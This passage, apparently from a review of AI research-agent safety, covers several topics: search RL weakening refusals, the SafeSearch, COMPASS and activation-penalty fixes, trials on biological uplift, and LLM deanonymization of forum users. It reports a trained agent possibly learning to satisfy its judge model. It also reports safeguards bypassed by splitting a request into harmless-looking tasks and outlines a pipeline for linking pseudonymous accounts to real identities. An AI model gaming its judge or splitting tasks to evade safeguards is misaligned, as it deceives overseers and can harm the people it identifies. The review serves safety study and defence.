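| Search-R1 | – | 57.8 | 43.9 |
| With SafeSearch training | 1.4 | 20.0 | 24.8 |
| With COMPASS training | – | 18.0 | 14.6 |

Access to search raised the rate in all three columns, and search RL usually raised it again, except in *SafeSearch*, where GRPO left the agent less harmful than before training. Yang and colleagues instead found that GRPO made queries less safe than PPO did. *SafeSearch* penalized drift from the starting model more strongly with GRPO, which could explain why the agent did not get worse, but not why it improved.

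Search RL can therefore weaken refusals, but how much depends on the model and the training settings. The evidence comes from fairly small open models trained to answer short factual questions. It may not apply to commercial agents, whose developers also train them on safety data.

### Training that rewards safety

SafeSearch mixes about 79,000 factual questions with 12,000 harmful requests. On a harmful request, an unsafe answer earns $-1.5$ and a safe one earns 1 to 4 points for helpfulness, so explaining the law or suggesting a safer alternative earns more than a bare refusal. Each safe search query also earns a small bonus, and each unsafe one incurs a larger penalty. Removing these query rewards raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1.4% to 6.1%. Removing the helpfulness points kept the answers safe but made them much less useful.

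The 7-billion-parameter agent lost no measurable accuracy on factual questions. It ran searches in response to 5% to 22% of the harmful requests, compared with 63% to 73% for an agent trained on accuracy alone. But the factual questions are mostly harmless trivia, so accuracy on them would not show whether the agent had started to refuse legitimate questions about drugs or weapons.

The method did much worse in tests by Shen and colleagues, where the rate of harmful answers was 20.0%. *SafeSearch* apparently used the same judge model for training and testing, so its agent may have learned to satisfy that judge, whereas Shen and colleagues used a different one. A stricter judge can't explain the whole gap, because their rate for the untrained agent was only about five points higher than the rate *SafeSearch* reported.

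COMPASS corrects single steps instead. A program explores many ways a harmful request could unfold over several searches and finds the earliest risky action. The model then writes a safer alternative to that action, and training makes the alternative more probable. Trained with 2,000 harmful requests, the Qwen agent scored 45.4% on the TriviaQA question set, compared with 48.4% for Search-R1. On the harder HotpotQA, their scores differed by less than a point.

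Yang and colleagues needed no harmful examples for training at all. Before RL, they found a direction $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ in the original model's activations that separates harmful searches from harmless ones. During RL, the reward for a search that begins with activation $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \max(0,\; \hat{\mathbf{h}}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}}).$$

About one in ten ordinary queries leans slightly in the harmful direction, which is enough for the model to learn from. With $\lambda = 16$, the penalty for a query with a typical lean of 0.04 is 0.64, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The penalty restored the original level of safety with little loss of accuracy. But Yang and colleagues tested it only with the prompts that had exposed the problem, and an attacker might find others.

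Software outside the model can also stop a harmful investigation. In tests by Shen and colleagues, a filter on unsafe queries lowered the untrained Qwen agent's rate of harmful answers only from 52.1% to 43.5%, because queries that look safe individually can still add up to a harmful report. Chen and colleagues instead ran their harmfulness probe at every stage and stopped the agent after six warnings, which reduced compliance on StrongREJECT from 42% to 5%. They warn that the monitor may also stop legitimate research.

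### Biological uplift

A harmful report matters most if it lets people do something they otherwise couldn't. Safety researchers call this *uplift*, and biology is the area they worry about most.

In its February 2025 system card for deep research, OpenAI rated the biological risk as medium, but warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In July, OpenAI chose to treat ChatGPT agent, which includes deep research, as having High capability in biology and chemistry, and activated the safeguards for that level. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. Anthropic had already applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, partly because in its trials the model helped novices with tasks related to acquiring bioweapons.

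The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked in a laboratory on tasks that model the production of a virus. About half had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The others could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without the usual safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

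This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and usually got further before failing. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

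The same generation of models helped far more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices answer hard biology questions or complete programming tasks. Those given access to AI, including one Gemini Deep Research request per hour, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They outscored experts on three of four tests, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

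The two studies are consistent if AI in mid-2025 already supplied much of the knowledge but little of the manual skill. Many participants in the laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show what healthy cells or careful handling look like. Neither study separates the effect of a research agent from that of a chat model. Both tested models that are now well over a year old, so they provide little evidence of how much current agents could help, especially someone who already has laboratory experience.

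### Identifying people from what they write

Many synthetic training questions ask an agent to identify someone from vague clues. Working out who is behind a pseudonymous account is much the same task, except that the answer is a private person.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. All had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their public profiles, so their identities were known. A model summarised each person's posts into a profile of stated and inferred facts, such as career history and interests. The researchers removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent with web search to find the person. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest.

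Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. The researchers estimate that the same work could take a person hours. They used existing models without special training.

These users had chosen to link their real names to their accounts, so they had little reason to hide details in their posts. Most pseudonymous people would be harder to identify. The agent identified 25% to 52% of the users in two smaller sets from Reddit.

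Its errors would also matter more in a broader search. Among 1,000 accounts like those in the test, the agent would name about 669 people correctly and 74 wrongly. If it correctly identified only a tenth as many people in another set of 1,000 accounts, but named the wrong person just as often, it would name 67 correctly and 74 wrongly, so more than half of the names it gave would be wrong.

The researchers also tried the agent on partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent apparently identified nine, although nobody could confirm every match. A description of a research project can be enough to find the published paper and its author.

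An attacker with a large collection of candidate profiles can work faster without an autonomous agent. Lermen and colleagues had a model extract facts from each account, found similar profiles with a vector search, and had a stronger model compare the closest matches. When they set the method so that 99% of the matches it reported were correct, it linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile. The vector search alone linked 4.4%, and an older method without language models linked 0.1%. However, every account in this test had a match in the collection, which a real attacker could not assume.

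The profile from the first step is already a small dossier, and someone who knows the target's name could ask an agent for one without having to identify anyone. Lermen and colleagues measured how often the agent found the right person, but not how accurate or intrusive such profiles are.

They doubt that AI providers can reliably block this use. An earlier attack on the same interviews got past safeguards by splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless, much as a research agent splits up any request. Looking up a conference speaker or a company's former staff is normal research. A provider might notice an account that runs hundreds of similar searches about different people, but open models run without such monitoring.

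Forums could also limit bulk downloads of users' posts, and organisations could withhold interview transcripts instead of relying on redaction. Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent's code and exact prompts to make misuse harder. They argue that platforms and users should stop assuming that pseudonyms offer much protection, because pseudonyms mostly worked by making people too expensive to identify.
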